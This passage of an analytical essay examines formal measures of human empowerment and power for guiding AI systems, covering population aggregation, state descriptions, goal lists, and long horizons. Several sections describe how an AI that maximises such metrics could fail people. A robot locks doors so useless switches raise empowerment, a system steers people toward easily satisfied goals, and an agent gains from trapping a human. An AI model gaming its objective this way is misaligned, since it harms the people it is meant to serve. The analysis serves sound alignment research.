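| 0 | infinite | undefined | −32.9 | failure |

The average no longer rewards a smaller population as such, but it gives 8 billion equally powerful people the same score as one of them. It also still rises when someone weak dies. In the pair with 4 bits and 0 bits, the death of the person with 0 bits would raise M from 0.91 to 4. Adopting the average also means giving up disempowerment focus, because adding an all-powerful person now raises the score.

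The fixed roster counts deaths as losses, which is what most people would want. But it ignores everyone born later, so after 150 years a flourishing civilization would get the same score as an extinct one. The roster can also create strange incentives. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues that AI systems should aim to empower people, but concedes that a system with a narrow list of specific people to empower may seek to end reproduction. He expects the problem to shrink as the target becomes broader, such as humanity in general. The formula for P suggests otherwise, since a sum over whoever is alive makes every birth a loss.

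Requiring a minimum population prevents extinction from scoring well, but someone has to choose the minimum. Above it, the original P is still higher for smaller populations, so reducing 8 billion people to 1 billion would raise P by 3 bits. The score would be highest exactly at the minimum, where one more death would count as failure.

A more thorough fix compares each person's power, I, with a reference level, c. Each person contributes 2^(−ξc) − 2^(−ξI) to the total, so an empty population scores zero. Adding someone raises the total if their power is above c and lowers it if below.

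If c is 0 and ξ is 1, a person with 1 bit of power contributes 0.5 and nobody can contribute more than 1. A population of people with 1 bit each would therefore outrank any population less than half its size, however powerful the people in the smaller one are. This resembles what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller, flourishing one.

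A higher c avoids that result, but adding many people slightly below c can then count as worse than adding one person with no power. This resembles the sadistic conclusion, that adding a few miserable lives can be better than adding many decent ones. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) looks for rules that avoid both while still satisfying anonymity, equity, efficiency and continuity. The paper is about well-being, and a rule for power would also need a reason for its choice of reference level.

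### What individual figures leave out

Individualism rules out counting what people can only do together. Suppose ten people can each attain any of four private goals, which gives them 2 bits of power each. Someone then invents a vaccine that would eradicate a disease if all ten helped to distribute it. Each person now has five possible goals, and in the behaviour model, people help only if eradication is their own goal, which happens one time in five. So the chance that the other nine all help is about one in two million. The invention therefore adds less than a trillionth of a bit to each person's power, even though the ten could eradicate the disease if they agreed to do it.

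The result would be very different if the model predicted that people help when asked. P can therefore include cooperation, but only as much as the behaviour model predicts. If the model omits treaties, health services or people's habit of volunteering when asked, P will miss most of what makes a civilization more powerful than a crowd.

The same averaging over other people's goals works well for Cohen's locked room, where only one of ten people can leave. Suppose each person wants to leave half the time, and everyone who tries has an equal chance of reaching the key first. A person who wants to leave then succeeds about 20% of the time, while a person who wants to stay always succeeds. With ζ = 2, each person therefore has log₂(1 + 0.04), or about 0.06 bits. Assuming that nobody else would try to leave would give each person a full bit.

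Heitzig and Potham suggest an extension to subgroups that would define collective goals for each group, work out how well the group could attain them, and base P on the resulting figures. They don't say how to combine the figures, and the existing formula would not work well. Ten people can form 1,023 groups, not counting the empty one. If their choices are independent and each person has 2 bits, the full group has 20. With ξ = 1, the terms for all the groups add up to 8.3, and the full group accounts for about a ten-millionth of that. Doubling what all ten can do together would barely change P, because the formula is designed to give little weight to the powerful, and large groups have the most power.

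The measure could also count organisations as members. Cannell regards agency as a matter of levels, with companies and other groups as agents too. But anonymity would then give a company the same weight as a person, and people could change the score by registering more companies.

Individual figures also don't show who has power over whom, which matters when one person wants the ability to take away another's choices. Suppose Ana can attain any of four goals and Ben any of three, so that P is 0.78 with ξ = 1. If Ben then gets a key to Ana's room, he can attain a fourth goal, locking her in, which would leave her unable to attain any of hers.

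The key raises Ben's power from 1.58 bits to 2. The model assumes that he pursues each of his four goals equally often, so Ana's chance of attaining each of hers falls to 75%. With ζ = 2, her power falls from 2 bits to 1.17, and P falls to 0.53. The key therefore lowers P even if Ben never uses it.

The size of the loss depends on the list of goals. If Ben had a thousand harmless goals instead of three, then in the model he would lock Ana in only once in 1,001 cases, and P would fall by just 0.003 bits, even though he would have the same key and could do the same things with it. A modeller who described Ben's harmless goals in finer detail would make Ana look safer without changing her situation.

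## Which differences between outcomes the measures count

Descriptions of states cause the same problem as lists of goals. Every count of reachable futures depends on which differences the description includes, and nobody cares about most of the differences a civilization can make.

Suppose a civilization can adopt any of 1,000 constitutions, which gives it log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits of empowerment. Someone then builds a box with 20 on-off switches that do nothing except stay where people put them. The switches have 2²⁰ settings, or about a million, so including them in the description of outcomes adds 20 bits of empowerment. The table compares the loss if the box breaks with the loss if one constitution becomes permanent. Figures in this section without a source are new calculations.

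| Measure | Before | Box breaks | Constitution becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable outcomes | 1,048,576,000 | 1,000 | 1,048,576 |
| Empowerment, bits | 29.97 | 9.97 | 20 |
| POWER, separate reward for every combination | practically 1 | 0.9990 | 0.999999 |
| POWER, rewards depend only on the constitution | 0.9990 | 0.9990 | 0.5 |

In the first three rows, breaking the box is the greater loss. Only the last row matches common sense, because someone has already decided that goals concern the constitution and not the switches. A real civilization has far more than 20 switches. If people could leave each of a billion grains of sand in either of two places, the sand would add a billion bits, and losing every constitution but one would barely change the total.

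A modeller can respond by describing the world more coarsely, choosing a sensor that registers only some features, or listing the goals people might have. We first explain why plain counting is hard to avoid, then discuss these responses.

### Why simple axioms lead to counting

Economists have studied how to rank sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three axioms:

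- Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets never changes which of them offers more freedom. This axiom is called independence.

Together, the axioms allow only one ranking of sets, which is by the number of options they contain. The proof swaps options one at a time. Someone who can travel only by train is as free as someone who can travel only by bus. If both can also walk, independence implies that they are still equally free. Repeated swaps show that all sets of the same size rank equally, and by the second axiom larger sets rank above smaller ones. Empowerment in a deterministic world gives the same ranking.

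Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle naive. Bervoets and Gravel (2006) give a counterexample in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*. Having to drive a blue car may leave someone as free as having to take the train. But if we add a red car to both sets, independence implies that a choice between a blue car and a red car offers as much freedom as a choice between a train and a red car, which few people would accept. Independence fails with near-duplicates because the value of a new option depends on what is already in the set. If the two cars are so alike that nobody cares which they drive, the second axiom fails too.

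Pattanaik and Xu later proposed counting groups of similar options instead. This would put all million settings of the switches into one group and leave 1,000 constitutions. Bervoets and Gravel object that the rule treats any two options as either similar or dissimilar, with no degrees in between. Their own rule compares sets by their two most dissimilar members, so if walking and the train are the most dissimilar ways to travel, having only those two is as good as having a car and a bike as well. By this rule, a civilization that kept only its two most dissimilar constitutions would lose nothing. Bervoets and Gravel acknowledge this weakness and suggest breaking ties by comparing the next most dissimilar pair, and so on.

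Gustafsson (2010), in *Freedom of choice and expected compromise*, measures freedom of choice by the average distance between a randomly chosen possible option and the nearest one on offer. Suppose policies lie on a line from 0 to 1. If the only policy on offer is in the middle, the average distance is 0.25, and adding a million more policies close to the middle hardly reduces it. Offering just two policies, at 0.25 and 0.75, reduces it to 0.125. I think this rule handles near-duplicates most sensibly, but like the others it requires someone to say how far apart two outcomes are.

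### A coarser description

Coarse-graining means treating many detailed states as one. If the modeller ignores the switches and records only the constitution, the civilization again measures 9.97 bits. But it is hard to justify ignoring the switches rather than the constitution. One line of research, on causal emergence, uses a formula to choose the level of description.

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced the theory of causal emergence in 2013. Its central quantity, effective information, is the mutual information between a system's present state and its next state when an experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often. Empowerment instead uses the input frequencies that maximize the mutual information between inputs and outcomes.

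*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) describes a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves at random to one of those seven. The eighth state always leads back to itself. The detailed description has 0.54 bits of effective information (0.55 in the paper), because knowing that the system is in one of the first seven states says almost nothing about which state comes next. If we group those seven into one state, the new description has two states, each of which always leads to itself, and its effective information is 1 bit.

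Hoel explains the gain by splitting effective information into two factors, effectiveness and size, which is the logarithm of the number of states. Effectiveness is high when each state leads reliably to one next state (determinism) and low when many states lead to the same one (degeneracy). Grouping the states cuts the size from 3 bits to 1 but raises effectiveness from 18% to 100%. With a million states instead of eight, the detailed description would have about 0.00002 bits of effective information, and the grouped one would still have 1 bit.

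For a civilization, a coarser description of outcomes may well be more informative than a detailed one. Forecasters can predict a country's grain consumption fairly well, but nobody can predict what each person will eat tomorrow.

It does not solve the problem of the switches, however. They stay where people put them, so every setting leads to exactly one next setting, and the detailed description is already fully effective. It has 29.97 bits of effective information, and dropping the switches reduces this to 9.97, so a modeller who picked the description with the most effective information would keep the box. Noise and redundancy lower effective information, but a trivial difference can be perfectly reliable. In another of Hoel's examples, a dimmer with 256 brightness levels has 8 bits and an ordinary light switch has 1. Those figures are right for causation, but they are little help in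 measuring power if people only ever want the light on or off.

Coarse-graining cannot increase empowerment either. Hoel shows that grouping states can raise effective information by changing how often the experimenter tries each state. In the eight-state system, grouping means the experimenter tries the eighth state half the time instead of an eighth of the time. Empowerment is a channel capacity, which is calculated with the frequencies that give the most information, so effective information cannot exceed it at any level. The eight-state system has a capacity of 1 bit both before and after grouping.

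Other objections concern the theory itself. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports the philosopher Dewhurst's argument that the theory offers a way to explain systems but does not identify new causal powers at the higher level. This matters little to someone who only wants a useful description. A more practical difficulty is that the calculation requires the system's detailed dynamics, which nobody has for a society. *Emergence* (2025) describes an application to protein networks in more than 1,800 species, but the researchers had those networks as data.

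The modeller also needs to group the system's states. As *Emergence* explains, the modeller can fix the grouping in advance or search for the one with the most effective information. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways and 20 states in about 52 trillion. Hoel (2025) notes in *Causal Emergence 2.0* that most possible groupings describe a system's causal workings poorly.

A grouping can also give wrong forecasts. Suppose a modeller sorts countries into democracies and autocracies. One democracy has stable courts and another is a year away from a coup. The detailed model puts them in different groups next year, but the coarse model gives both the same forecast. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) therefore requires that the coarse description reproduce the system's dynamics at its own level and that each coarse state adequately represent the detailed states it covers.

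Hoel's 2016 paper answers two further objections. The first is that grouping states could never help if, at the finest physical level, each state led to exactly one next state and no two states led to the same one. Hoel replies that physicists have not settled whether this is so, and that the theory would still help wherever the finest level is unknown or too noisy to measure. The second is that the experimenter imposes the result by choosing which states to try. He replies that systems in nature also receive regular patterns of input, some of which may correspond to a coarse description. By 2025 he regarded the theory's reliance on effective information as a problem in itself, partly because that measure underestimates emergence. Fernando Rosas and colleagues have proposed a definition of emergence that needs no grouping. These disputes are about causation, and there would still be no reason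 for a better measure of causation to exclude a reliable switch.

### A chosen sensor

A modeller can also keep the detailed description and specify which features of the outcome count. Shah and colleagues do this in their formula for empowerment. A sensor C selects the part that counts from the full future state X, giving Y = CX, and empowerment is calculated only over Y. If C measures only the constitution, the box with 20 switches adds nothing to empowerment.

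A sensor requires less than a coarser model does. The calculation still runs on the detailed states and sorts them by reading only at the end, so the two democracies can have different futures even if the sensor gives them the same reading today. Using a sensor still requires a detailed model.

The modeller has to choose the sensor's precision as well as its features. Shah and colleagues add noise to every reading, because an agent that could control and observe a continuous quantity exactly would have infinite capacity. For a quantity that people fully control, one more decimal digit adds log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. A statistical office that published 1,000 such figures, each independent of the others, could add more than 3,000 bits to the nation's measured power by printing one more digit of each.

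Differences that the sensor doesn't record have no effect on the measure. If the sensor records only economic statistics, a country that lost the ability to keep a minority language alive would show no loss of power. Such omissions matter more if people or machines act to increase the measured power. Shah and colleagues expect different sensors to produce qualitatively different patterns of group behaviour, so societies guided by different indicators might become quite unlike each other.

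### A family of goals

The third approach lists goals and ignores differences that don't affect whether any of them is met. Heitzig and Potham's measure, individual power, works this way. If the possible goals are the 1,000 constitutions and people can attain any of them with certainty, they have 9.97 bits of power with or without the box. If the modeller also lists each setting of the switches as a goal, the box counts again.

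One way to restrict the list is to include only what a reasonable person might want. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden took this approach to freedom of choice in the 1980s. They called an option significant if at least one reasonable person would prefer it to everything else in the set. They considered three principles: adding a significant option increases freedom, adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged, and all sets with a single option offer equal freedom.

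No consistent ranking satisfies all three principles if every reasonable person prefers one option to another. Suppose everyone prefers a decent constitution to a famine. Adding the constitution to the famine increases freedom, while adding the famine to the constitution changes nothing. Both additions produce the same set, so having only the constitution must give more freedom than having only the famine, which contradicts the third principle. Once goals decide which options count, it becomes hard to keep the quality of outcomes out of the measure. POWER does include it, since if the goals share preferences like this one, the traveller in a dead end has more POWER when the dead end is pleasant.

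Choosing a state description, a sensor or a family of goals is therefore partly a value judgement. Two modellers can agree about every fact and still report different amounts of power for the same civilization, because they disagree about which differences matter. Anyone who publishes such a figure needs to include the state description and the list of goals.

### From attainable goals to empowerment

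Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved a chain of inequalities relating measures based on goals to measures without goals. They consider one person and one robot over a fixed number of steps. The person has one of N possible goals, all equally likely, and the robot does not know which one.

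The link between the measures is a quantity called goal revelation. It is the mutual information between the person's goal and the trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of states that follows. If an observer could always work out the goal from what happened, goal revelation would be log₂ N bits. If events went the same way whatever the person wanted, it would be 0. The chain is

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

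B is a floor calculated from individual power, I. If no trajectory satisfies two goals at once, and I is at least 0,

B = c · I + (1 − c) · log₂((N − 2ᴵ)/(N − 1)), where c = 2ᴵ/N

B is a floor because an observer can guess a person's goal by checking which goal the person attained. This guess is right at least as often as people attain their goals, and Fano's inequality converts a minimum rate of correct guesses into a minimum number of bits. B rises with individual power and reaches log₂ N when every goal is certain to be attained.

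Directed information measures the information that flows from the person's actual actions to the states that follow. It is at least as large as goal revelation because a goal can affect the world only through actions. Empowerment is at least as large as directed information because it is the maximum over all the ways the person could behave, including how they actually behave. This paper's version of empowerment covers the whole trajectory and lets the person react to events along the way.

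We can apply the chain to the earlier example by treating the civilization as one person with 1,000 possible goals, one for each constitution. If it can attain any of these goals with certainty, the floor, the goal revelation and the directed information are all 9.97 bits, while empowerment is at least 29.97 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the difference between empowerment and directed information the capacity margin. A machine that maximises empowerment has an incentive to enlarge this margin, even though it is of no use to someone pursuing a goal.

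### Two ways to score well and fail people

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case where a robot does that. A person stands in a hub with four rooms leading off it, and each possible goal is to enter a particular room. There is also a board with seven switches. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip one switch or wait. The robot decides whether the doors or the switches work.

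If the switches work, the person has eight distinguishable choices at each step (seven flips, or doing nothing), so there are 8³ = 512 trajectories and 9 bits of empowerment, but the person can't attain any of the four goals. If the doors work instead, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three times, or never. That gives 13 trajectories and 3.70 bits, and the person can attain each goal with certainty. A robot that maximises empowerment would lock the doors and turn on the switches. Its preference for the switches grows without limit as switches or steps are added.

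The result also holds when counting only final states, as in the original definition of empowerment, instead of whole trajectories. The working switches allow 64 final states (6 bits) and the working doors allow 5 (2.32 bits). Goal revelation gets this case right, with 0 bits for the switches and 2 bits for the doors.

Goal revelation also fails to detect when an interface swaps the outcomes people want. Suppose an interface offers two goals. In 90% of cases it delivers the one the person wants, and in the rest it ends in the same failure whichever goal the person had. If someone rewires it to swap the two goals' outcomes, an observer who knows about the rewiring still learns just as much about the person's goal, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the person's chance of success falls from 90% to 0, and the floor B falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

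Empowerment is also unchanged by the rewiring, because swapping the results of two actions leaves the channel's capacity the same. This is defensible if the person notices the swap, since they can then press the other button. With only two buttons, they would soon notice. But in a society where nobody understands how laws, markets and automated systems turn choices into results, people may carry on as before, and the difference between what they could control in principle and what they can actually get may last a long time. Individual power includes this difference, provided that the model of human behaviour is accurate.

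### Estimates from records, and a simulation

Individual power depends on how well a person would do with goals they don't have, which no record of events contains. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another floor from two statistics that designers could collect from the logs of a system in use. P is the share of interactions in which people attained the goal they were pursuing. K is the average number of goals on the list that an interaction satisfied, whether or not anyone intended them, so K/N is the success rate one would expect by chance. Goals may overlap here. The floor is

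goal revelation ≥ P · log₂(P/(K/N)) + (1 − P) · log₂((1 − P)/(1 − K/N))

Suppose there are ten goals and an average interaction satisfies two, so the success rate by chance is 20%. If people succeed 80% of the time, the floor is 1.2 bits. It is 0.32 bits if they succeed half the time, and 0 if they succeed 20% of the time. But it is also 0.32 bits if they never succeed, because consistent failure also gives information about what people wanted. Anyone monitoring the figure therefore has to check that the success rate P is above chance.

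The logs must also record what each person was trying to do. For a whole population, surveys might provide this, though people would have to report both their aims and their successes honestly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the floor only for monitoring, because a system rewarded for raising it would corrupt the measurement.

They also tested how often the measures agree without a designed trap, using 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person could choose from eight actions, each with random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve whichever goal they had.

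The chain held in all 50,000 states, as it must. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor were highest in the same state in 41.8%. The floor rises with individual power here, so the 41.8% figure also applies to goal revelation and individual power.

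The measures agreed roughly half the time, whereas random picks from the 50 states would have agreed only 2% of the time. The disagreements were also usually small. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But the simulation favoured agreement, because it contained no useless switches or rewired interfaces. Agreement also fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. A civilization has vastly more of both, so I expect the measures would disagree about the best state more often than they did here.

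Noise caused most of the loss of goal revelation in these environments. Of the 2.32 bits needed to identify one of five goals, an average of 1.69 were missing because different actions could lead to the same outcome, and another 0.14 because the same action was best for two goals. This second loss can be much larger elsewhere. If a hundred goals lead people to behave in only two ways, their behaviour reveals at most one bit about their goals, however successful they are.

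Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that all these results depend on the list of goals, and that a robot that maximises individual power can exploit the choice of list.

### Uncertainty about value

Filip Sondej's short hackathon paper, *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), proposes starting from the fact that nobody knows which goals people will eventually settle on, instead of fixing a list. Sondej first raises two objections to counting reachable states. The count includes irrelevant options, such as new ways to arrange sand in a desert or a million new ways to make oneself suffer. It also includes states that are reachable in principle but that nobody knows how to reach.

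A Rubik's cube illustrates the second complaint. It has about 43 quintillion positions, so over a long enough horizon it adds 65 bits of empowerment even for a person who cannot solve it. Sondej also describes three stars that orbit each other chaotically. A small push can lead to many different arrangements in the distant future, but nobody can aim for a particular one. Empowerment discounts these differences as noise only if the model includes the limits of human precision.

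Sondej's alternative is similar to POWER, but it uses realistic skill instead of perfect play, and a probability distribution over the goals people might actually come to have. The switches don't affect this measure if no likely goal concerns them.

The proposal differs from maximising the average of all the goals today. Suppose two goals are equally likely. Constitution A is worth 1 for the first goal and 0 for the second, B is the reverse, and C is worth 0.6 for both. If people had to choose permanently now, C would be best, since A and B each average 0.5. If they will know their goal before they choose, keeping A and B available is worth 1. Uncertainty that shrinks over time is therefore a reason to keep options open, and Sondej argues that it is the right reason.

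He built a version of the puzzle game Sokoban to illustrate this. The player must push coloured boxes onto targets of the same colour, and one wrong push can make a box impossible to retrieve. Some boxes show their colour only after two steps. A small trained agent waited to see the colour of such a box before pushing it.

In a second layout, a helper can push a box up into a large room or right into a corridor. A person could later move the box to eight places in the room, but to only two or three in the corridor, where all the targets are. Counting reachable states favours the room, even though the person can then never reach a target, while averaging over possible goals favours the corridor. Sondej played this layout by hand, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't test whether a trained agent would make the same choice.

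The distribution over goals is the weak point, as Sondej acknowledges. A system that maximises this measure could score well by steering people towards goals that are easy to satisfy. He suggests starting with a wide range of goals, perhaps submitted by anyone who wants to take part, though people might then misreport their goals to gain influence. He also suggests limiting how fast the distribution may change, to some number of bits per year. At one bit per year, it would take about ten years to go from 1,000 equally likely goals to certainty about one of them. This limit would slow manipulation, but it would equally slow changes that people had arrived at honestly.

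## What happens to the measures over very long horizons

Ten years is a short time for a civilization. Arguments about humanity's potential usually concern centuries, and a few concern billions of years. Every measure takes a horizon as an input, either a number of steps n or a discount factor γ, so we can lengthen it and see how the results change. The results depend mainly on whether people can undo their actions and on how long the effects of those actions last. As before, figures without a source are new calculations.

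### When everything can be undone

Suppose five towns lie along a road, and each year a traveller can move to a neighbouring town or stay put. Within one year, a traveller at the end of the road can reach two towns and a traveller in the middle can reach three. Within four years, both can reach all five. From then on they have the same reachable set and the same empowerment, log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The same thing happens in any finite deterministic world where an agent can stay put and can get from every state to every other.

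Differences in POWER between positions also shrink as γ approaches 1. An agent in a poor position can travel to a better one and then act as if it had started there. If the journey takes k steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two positions differ in POWER by at most 1 − γᵏ. Turner and colleagues prove this for states that can reach each other in one step. A setback that takes a century to repair could lower POWER by up to 0.63 if γ is 0.99 a year, but by at most 0.01 if γ is 0.9999.

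A collapse followed by a thousand-year dark age barely changes a sufficiently far-sighted measure, provided that recovery is certain. Only irreversible changes affect it much. Turner and colleagues show that when γ is exactly 1, POWER depends only on the states an agent can keep visiting forever, no matter how bad the states it passes through to reach them. They also prove that POWER is continuous at γ = 1, so if one state has strictly more POWER than another there, it also has more at discount factors close enough to 1.

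Oddly, these limits also never rise in a deterministic world. Anything people can reach after an invention was within reach before it, because they could reach the invention. With no limit on the horizon, the reachable set can therefore only stay the same or shrink. Printing and vaccines add nothing to it, since they were already reachable from the Stone Age. A reader of Harris's work asked whether babies would then have more power than adults, and Harris agreed that they would. The measures can register progress only if they use a finite horizon or a discount factor below 1.

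Recovery is usually uncertain, so the measures depend on how the horizon compares with the time recovery takes. Suppose a dictatorship has a 0.1% chance of falling each year, so that it lasts about a thousand years on average. With γ = 0.99, 91% of the discounted future lies under the dictatorship. With γ = 0.9999 the share is 9%, and with γ = 0.999999 it is 0.1%. As γ approaches 1, the share approaches zero, and so does the dictatorship's effect on the measures.

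Whether a change is reversible also depends on how states are described. If the description leaves out people who have died, a war followed by complete reconstruction returns the civilization to its earlier state. If each state includes a full record of the past, no earlier state can recur, so every step is irreversible. Heitzig and Potham assume for simplicity that no state in their model can occur twice.

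### Why far-sighted agents value central positions

Harris reports that longer horizons concentrate POWER in fewer states, which seems to be the opposite result. He calculated a single agent's POWER, with the usual uniform rewards, at every cell of several grids, including a 3×3 square, a maze and an irregular 220-cell grid.

In the maze, Harris raised the discount factor from 0.01 to 0.99. A short-sighted agent had about the same POWER at every junction, less in corridors and least at dead ends. As the factor rose, the highest values were concentrated in a few cells near the centre. He compares two junctions with the same number of exits. One is ten steps from the far corner, while the other is within seven steps of every cell. Only a far-sighted agent has much reason to prefer the second junction.

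Harris notes that the concentration is relative. POWER rises everywhere as the horizon grows, and the colours in his animated map are rescaled to the highest and lowest values in each frame. The road with five towns shows both effects at once. In the table, one town is worth 1 and the others 0, and each town is equally likely to be the valuable one.

| Discount factor | POWER at the end | POWER one town in | POWER in the middle | Position of "one town in" between lowest and highest |
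|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.422 | 0.622 | 0.640 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 0.888 | 0.942 | 0.960 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 75% |

As the horizon grows, the middle town stands out more on a rescaled map, but the absolute gap between the best and worst towns shrinks from 0.218 to 0.008.

Harris thinks the concentration hints at future conflict, because several far-sighted agents would value the same few positions, but he adds that experiments with one agent cannot establish this. The absolute figures weaken this worry where everyone can move freely, since a patient agent loses little by starting elsewhere, but the worry is stronger where a position gives a lasting advantage. In the two-agent maze described earlier, Harris found that the AI's gain from being able to trap the human appeared fairly abruptly as he raised the discount factor.

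### When the world forgets

Suppose a country's border is either open or closed, and everyone knows which it is at the start. Each year, people can reverse the setting or leave it alone, and then there is a 1% chance that an unforeseen event reverses it. If people write down a plan today that lists the years in which to reverse the border, the plan's effect on the final setting depends only on whether the number of planned reversals is odd or even. This effect gradually shrinks as random reversals accumulate over the years.

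| Length of the plan, years | Empowerment over the final setting, bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.013 |
| 500 | about a billionth |

The effects of most decisions in history seem to fade. Few people today would live differently if some medieval village had settled a boundary dispute the other way, and nobody could reliably return the world to how it was in 1300. But some changes can last for thousands of years, such as the extinction of the mammoth, the invention of a written language or the founding of a religion.

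A more realistic model would therefore combine a forgetful world with a few permanent steps. If the people who control the border also decide whether to hunt the mammoth to extinction, they have about 1 bit of empowerment over year 500, almost all of it from the mammoth. In both worlds, only irreversible steps make a lasting difference, but for different reasons. Travellers on the road keep all their options forever, while the people who planned the border never had much influence over the distant future.

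Extinction risks that nobody can influence would eventually dominate every measure. With a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 0.0045%, and every measure approaches its value for an empty world. At very long horizons, the assumption about whether people can reduce such risks may matter more than everything else in the model.

### Plans that respond to events

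People in year 500 can look at the border and reverse it if they want to, rather than follow a plan from year 0. The final setting then matches their choice 99% of the time, so empowerment is 0.92 bits at any horizon.

Engineers call a plan fixed in advance open-loop and one that responds to events closed-loop. Salge and colleagues note that most calculations of empowerment have used open-loop plans, for which the mathematics is simpler. Abel and colleagues credit Capdepuy with extending the definition to agents that respond. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write the closed-loop version as

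Empowerment = max Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁), summed over steps t = 1 to T

Each term is the information that the actions so far carry about the new state, beyond what the earlier states provide. The maximum covers every way of choosing actions in response to past events. It can't be lower than the open-loop figure, because it also covers fixed plans, whose actions don't depend on what happens.

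This version adds up control at every step, so it grows with the horizon. Five hundred years of control over the border come to about 460 bits, although the final setting accounts for less than one bit. Comparing different horizons requires dividing by the number of steps or looking only at the final state.

Whether a measure assumes fixed or responsive plans can change which situation looks best. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) built a grid with a narrow corridor leading to an open square patterned like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe, and on the other only up and down. A wrong move sends the agent to a trap from which it rarely escapes. Because even correct moves sometimes fail, an agent that follows a fixed plan soon loses track of which colour it is on. They calculated open-loop empowerment exactly for fixed plans of one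 to six steps and found that it was low in the square and fell as the plans grew longer. By this measure the agent should stay in the corridor. However, agents trained to respond to what they saw learned to reach many different parts of the square.

What people know limits what they can achieve by responding. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* treats control as reducing uncertainty about a system's state, and proves that each bit of information a controller gathers adds at most one bit to the reduction achievable with the best fixed plan. A later generation at the border needs to learn only whether it is open. But a generation that inherits complicated institutions and poor records may have no such simple observation to make, and would then have less control than its formal powers suggest.

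Most of the people who will respond to events over the next 500 years are not yet born. If they belong to the agent, as they do under Baum and colleagues' definition of civilization, the agent has 0.92 bits of power over the border in year 500. If the agent is only today's population, and it cannot predict what later people will want, it has almost none. Both results are valid because they measure the power of different agents.

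Later people are also part of the outcome, because people today influence who will exist and what they will want. Suppose parents could reliably teach every later generation to keep the border open, or to keep it closed. Today's people would then have about 0.92 bits of empowerment over year 500 after all. Later people would still have their own 0.92 bits, because empowerment depends on what they could do, whatever their parents taught them. The two figures can't be added, since the teaching works only if later people don't use their own power to do otherwise.

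Over billions of years, a civilization's values might drift so far that we would hesitate to say the original civilization had survived. Ord (2021) raises this problem in *The Edges of Our Universe* and finds it unclear whether such drift would usually be good or bad. A measure that counts all successors as members cannot detect this kind of replacement, but restricting it to successors who share our values would make every disagreement with our grandchildren count as a loss of power.

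### Adding up power over time

Once later people count as members, we need a rule for combining the aggregate power P of different years. Heitzig and Potham use

T = −log₂ Σ γᵘ · 2^(−ηP(u)), summed over years u = 0, 1, 2, …

L = −log₂ E[2^(−ρT)]

T scores one possible course of events, and L combines all possible courses, with E denoting the average over them. The discount factor γ here gives later years less weight and is separate from the one in goal-attainment capability.

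The positive number η (eta) sets how strongly T penalises inequality between times. Suppose two generations live 30 years apart, γ is 0.99 and η is 1. If P is 2 for both generations, T is 1.20. If P is 4 for the earlier generation and 0 for the later one, T is 0.32, and if those values are swapped, T is −0.07. Of these three cases, the even division scores highest, and the uneven division scores higher when the earlier generation has more power.

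This preference for the earlier generation comes from an axiom called impatience, which requires that moving power to an earlier time always raise T. The axioms lead to three possible formulas, including a plain weighted sum of P, and Heitzig and Potham choose the one that is averse to inequality because they want an AI system to smooth power over time. Their disempowerment focus, applied to moments instead of people, seems to rule out the other two anyway, because a final moment in which everyone is all-powerful would make them infinite.

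The positive number ρ (rho) does the same for uncertainty. If T is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed T of 0.91 when ρ is 1, and 0.50 when ρ is 2. Small chances of disaster also have a large effect. When ρ is 1, a 1% chance that T falls from 20 to 0 reduces L from 20 to 6.6. Setting ρ to 1 also makes it possible to calculate L one step at a time, working back from the end.

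A longer future can lower the score, for the same reason that a larger population lowers P. Each year adds a positive term to the sum in T, and a bigger sum means a lower T. For example, one world might end next year, with everyone at 0 bits in its final state, while in another the same people have equal power for many centuries. With γ = 0.99 and both η and ξ at 1, the lasting world scores higher only if each person has more than 6.64 bits, or about 100 options. This threshold rises as the measure discounts the future less, and with γ = 0.9999 each person needs about 10,000 options.

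Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a convention that would solve this. They treat the final state as repeating until the end of the period when events end early. An extinct civilization would then add a large term every year, and survival would score higher than extinction whenever the survivors had any power.

### Discounting future people's power

A factor of 0.99 a year sounds mild, but it gives year 500 a weight of only about 0.7%.

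| Discount factor per year | Weight of year 100 | Weight of year 500 | Weight of year 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 61% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 95% | 37% |

With η = 1 and γ = 0.99, about 152 people with no power in year 500 count as much as one such person today. For year 1,000, the number is about 23,000. This discounting has the same effect as raising the aggregate power of the year-500 population by 7.25 bits.

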